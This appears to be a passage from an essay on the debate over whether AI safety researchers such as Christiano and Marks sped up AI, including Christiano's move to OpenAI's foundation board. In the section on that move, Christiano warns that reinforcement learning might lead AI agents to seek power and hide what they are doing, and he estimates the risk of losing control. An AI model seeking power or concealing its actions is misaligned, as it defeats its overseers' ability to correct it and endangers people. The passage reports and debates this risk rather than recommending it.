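Sam Marks of Anthropic treated the essay as possible advice about his own career. As he read about Christiano's decisions, he kept thinking he would have made the same ones. He accepts that if those decisions made things worse, he should change what he does, and he doesn't plan to argue that this time is different. But he thinks Ngo counted the harm and assumed the benefit was close to zero.

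Marks's main example of a benefit is that today's models do much less damage than they could. Ngo replied that many things have gone better than he expected, but mostly through luck. He declined to weigh all the benefits against the harms because doing so would depend on the same counterfactuals that he thinks nobody can evaluate reliably. His position is consistent, but it means he can't show that the results were bad overall, even though he may be able to show that people reasoned badly.

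The answer also depends on what people compare the record with. Suppose that, by the time AI reaches a certain level of capability, researchers would have solved 10 of 100 important safety problems if the safety community had never existed. With its members split between safety and capabilities, they have solved 30, and if all its members had stuck to safety, they would have solved 50. The community then added 20 solutions when it could have added 40. Several commenters disagreed with Ngo partly because they had different comparisons in mind. One thought the record was clearly good compared with having no safety community, but might not be compared with a community that had stuck to safety.

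Some of the benefits should probably count for less than they seem to. One commenter used a distinction by Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, between problems that companies can easily see and those they can't. Companies will work on the visible problems anyway once these hinder business, so safety researchers may do more good by spending the early years on the hidden ones. Another commenter replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough to make the world stop until somebody solves it, so an early start on a visible problem can still matter a great deal.

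### Honest disagreement

Other replies accepted most of the history but not the psychological explanation. One commenter argued that alignment is so poorly understood that people will disagree about strategy without any self-deception. For example, someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives will dislike anything that speeds up AI, while someone who cares more about how good the future is if humanity does survive may accept a little more risk. The commenter thought the safety community had sped AI up by two to four years at most, which is a long time by most estimates in this debate.

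Another commenter pointed out that many people who worry about AI also want it to cure cancer and end poverty, and think their own decisions change the risk only slightly. A researcher who believed this from the start had nothing to rationalise. A third commenter thought that people in the field are more excited by AI than repelled by it, and that this makes them careless about advancing it.

Ngo's explanation and these replies can both be true, even of the same person. The departures of Irving, Hilton and Christiano don't settle the matter, because leaving a laboratory is weak evidence of how someone reasoned while working there.

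### Influence from the inside

Another defence is that somebody was always going to build AI, so it is better if the builders worry about it. One commenter asked Ngo to imagine that, 15 years ago, everyone concerned about extinction had refused to do anything that might advance AI. The commenter argued that Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on, perhaps more slowly. Safety advocates would have visited senators as outsiders, with no warnings from company leaders to quote, and the companies might have campaigned against them.

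Part of this argument is hard to dispute. The 2023 statement on extinction got so much attention largely because the heads of leading laboratories signed it. But the argument shows only that it helps to have some worried people in charge, not that they had to invent so much of the technology or that they will act on the worry when doing so requires sacrifice. Ngo replied that the community has too often treated people's stated concern about the risk as evidence that the concern guides their decisions.

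The two sides differ less on which jobs people should take today than their arguments suggest. Marks thinks it is very unlikely that speeding up a favourite AI company is the best way to improve the world. He considers safety teams at the companies a good option, but he also recommends government testing institutes and independent groups such as METR, and thinks some of his counterparts at the companies should consider moving to one of these. He calls joining a laboratory to gain political leverage inside it a weak plan, although he has generally found Anthropic's leaders responsive to good arguments.

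### Christiano returns to OpenAI

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, announced that Christiano was joining its board. He would also be a non-voting observer on the company's board and a member of the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything else related to OpenAI.

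Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can demand safeguards and stop OpenAI from releasing a model. That is more formal power than most safety researchers have ever had. But a dangerous model could also do harm before release, during training or internal use.

In a personal statement, Christiano put the chance that rapid AI progress leads to a catastrophic and permanent loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable. He was joining OpenAI because he thought it could reduce the danger significantly if it rose to the occasion. He added that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and that people should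 judge AI companies by behaviour they can verify from outside.

Christiano traced part of the danger to reinforcement learning, which might lead AI agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He had helped bring reinforcement learning to language models, but his statement was about the future and did not reassess that earlier work.

Ngo was sad and disappointed. He said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with little integrity, and he left the online workspace of Constellation, a research community where Christiano's ideas have been influential. Another critic, who thinks technical work for OpenAI is unethical, considered the board seat defensible and trusted Christiano to resign publicly if necessary. Others thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to speak less freely in public in exchange for a role inside a powerful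 institution, as long as other people stay independent.

That trust prompted a question about Christiano's past, and he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to criticise the company, and had never addressed this publicly. He disputed one critic's account of the agreement's practical effect, and said that he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still owned none. The critic who had asked whether he would blow the whistle found his full explanation fairly reasonable.

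Even so, Christiano wrote his 2023 defence of RLHF after signing that agreement, and readers didn't know about it. The agreement may not weaken his arguments, since they concerned a method and not the company's conduct. But readers can't weigh interests that an author doesn't disclose, and a former employee's silence may reflect a contract rather than approval.

### What would make a self-assessment informative

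Predictions are most useful when they are recorded before the result is known. Ngo notes that Amodei and Leike expected rapid progress when few others did, but also expected AGI to exist by now. Because they committed to these views beforehand, anyone can see that they were right about rapid progress but wrong about when AGI would arrive. No such forecast is known for the safety research that GPT-3 was supposed to make possible.

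In December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Christiano predicted that 5 to 50 per cent of total investment in AI would go to alignment, depending on how serious the risk looked. He expected concern about the risk to delay AI by three to six months if the danger was significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. The critic he was talking to expected only 1 to 5 per cent of investment to go to alignment. Christiano guessed that they would end up disagreeing about which spending counted as real alignment work. Checking their investment forecasts would therefore require an agreed definition of alignment work, and outsiders would also need to see the companies' accounts.

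Researchers can also say in advance what would make them change course. Ngo plans to reconsider his priorities if, by the end of 2026, he hasn't made significant progress on agent foundations, the theory of how intelligent agents reason. He will judge for himself what counts as significant.

Marks has a test that is easier for others to check. He asks whether he would be glad for every AI company to know about his research. If so, he probably isn't doing it mainly to help Anthropic win. He admits he has been publishing less and says this may be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is dull or tied to Anthropic's own training methods. Some would also make models more commercially valuable, and he would have to argue with colleagues to publish it.

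Reviewers of such claims shouldn't depend on the company or the person they are judging. Marks advises anyone considering a job at an AI company to talk to thoughtful people who don't work at one, because employees may overstate the good they do. An outside reviewer of a past project would need the original proposal, the objections colleagues raised at the time and a record of how the company used the result. Ngo prefers honest public conversations among individuals to a central court, but the participants would also need documents that companies usually keep private.

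Christiano's new position would be a good place to start. His risk estimates are clear, but they imply an 85 per cent chance of no such catastrophe within three years, so three years without one would hardly show whether he was right. He could instead publish how often he expects the committee to delay a model, what evidence should make it do so, and what OpenAI would have to do for him to resign.
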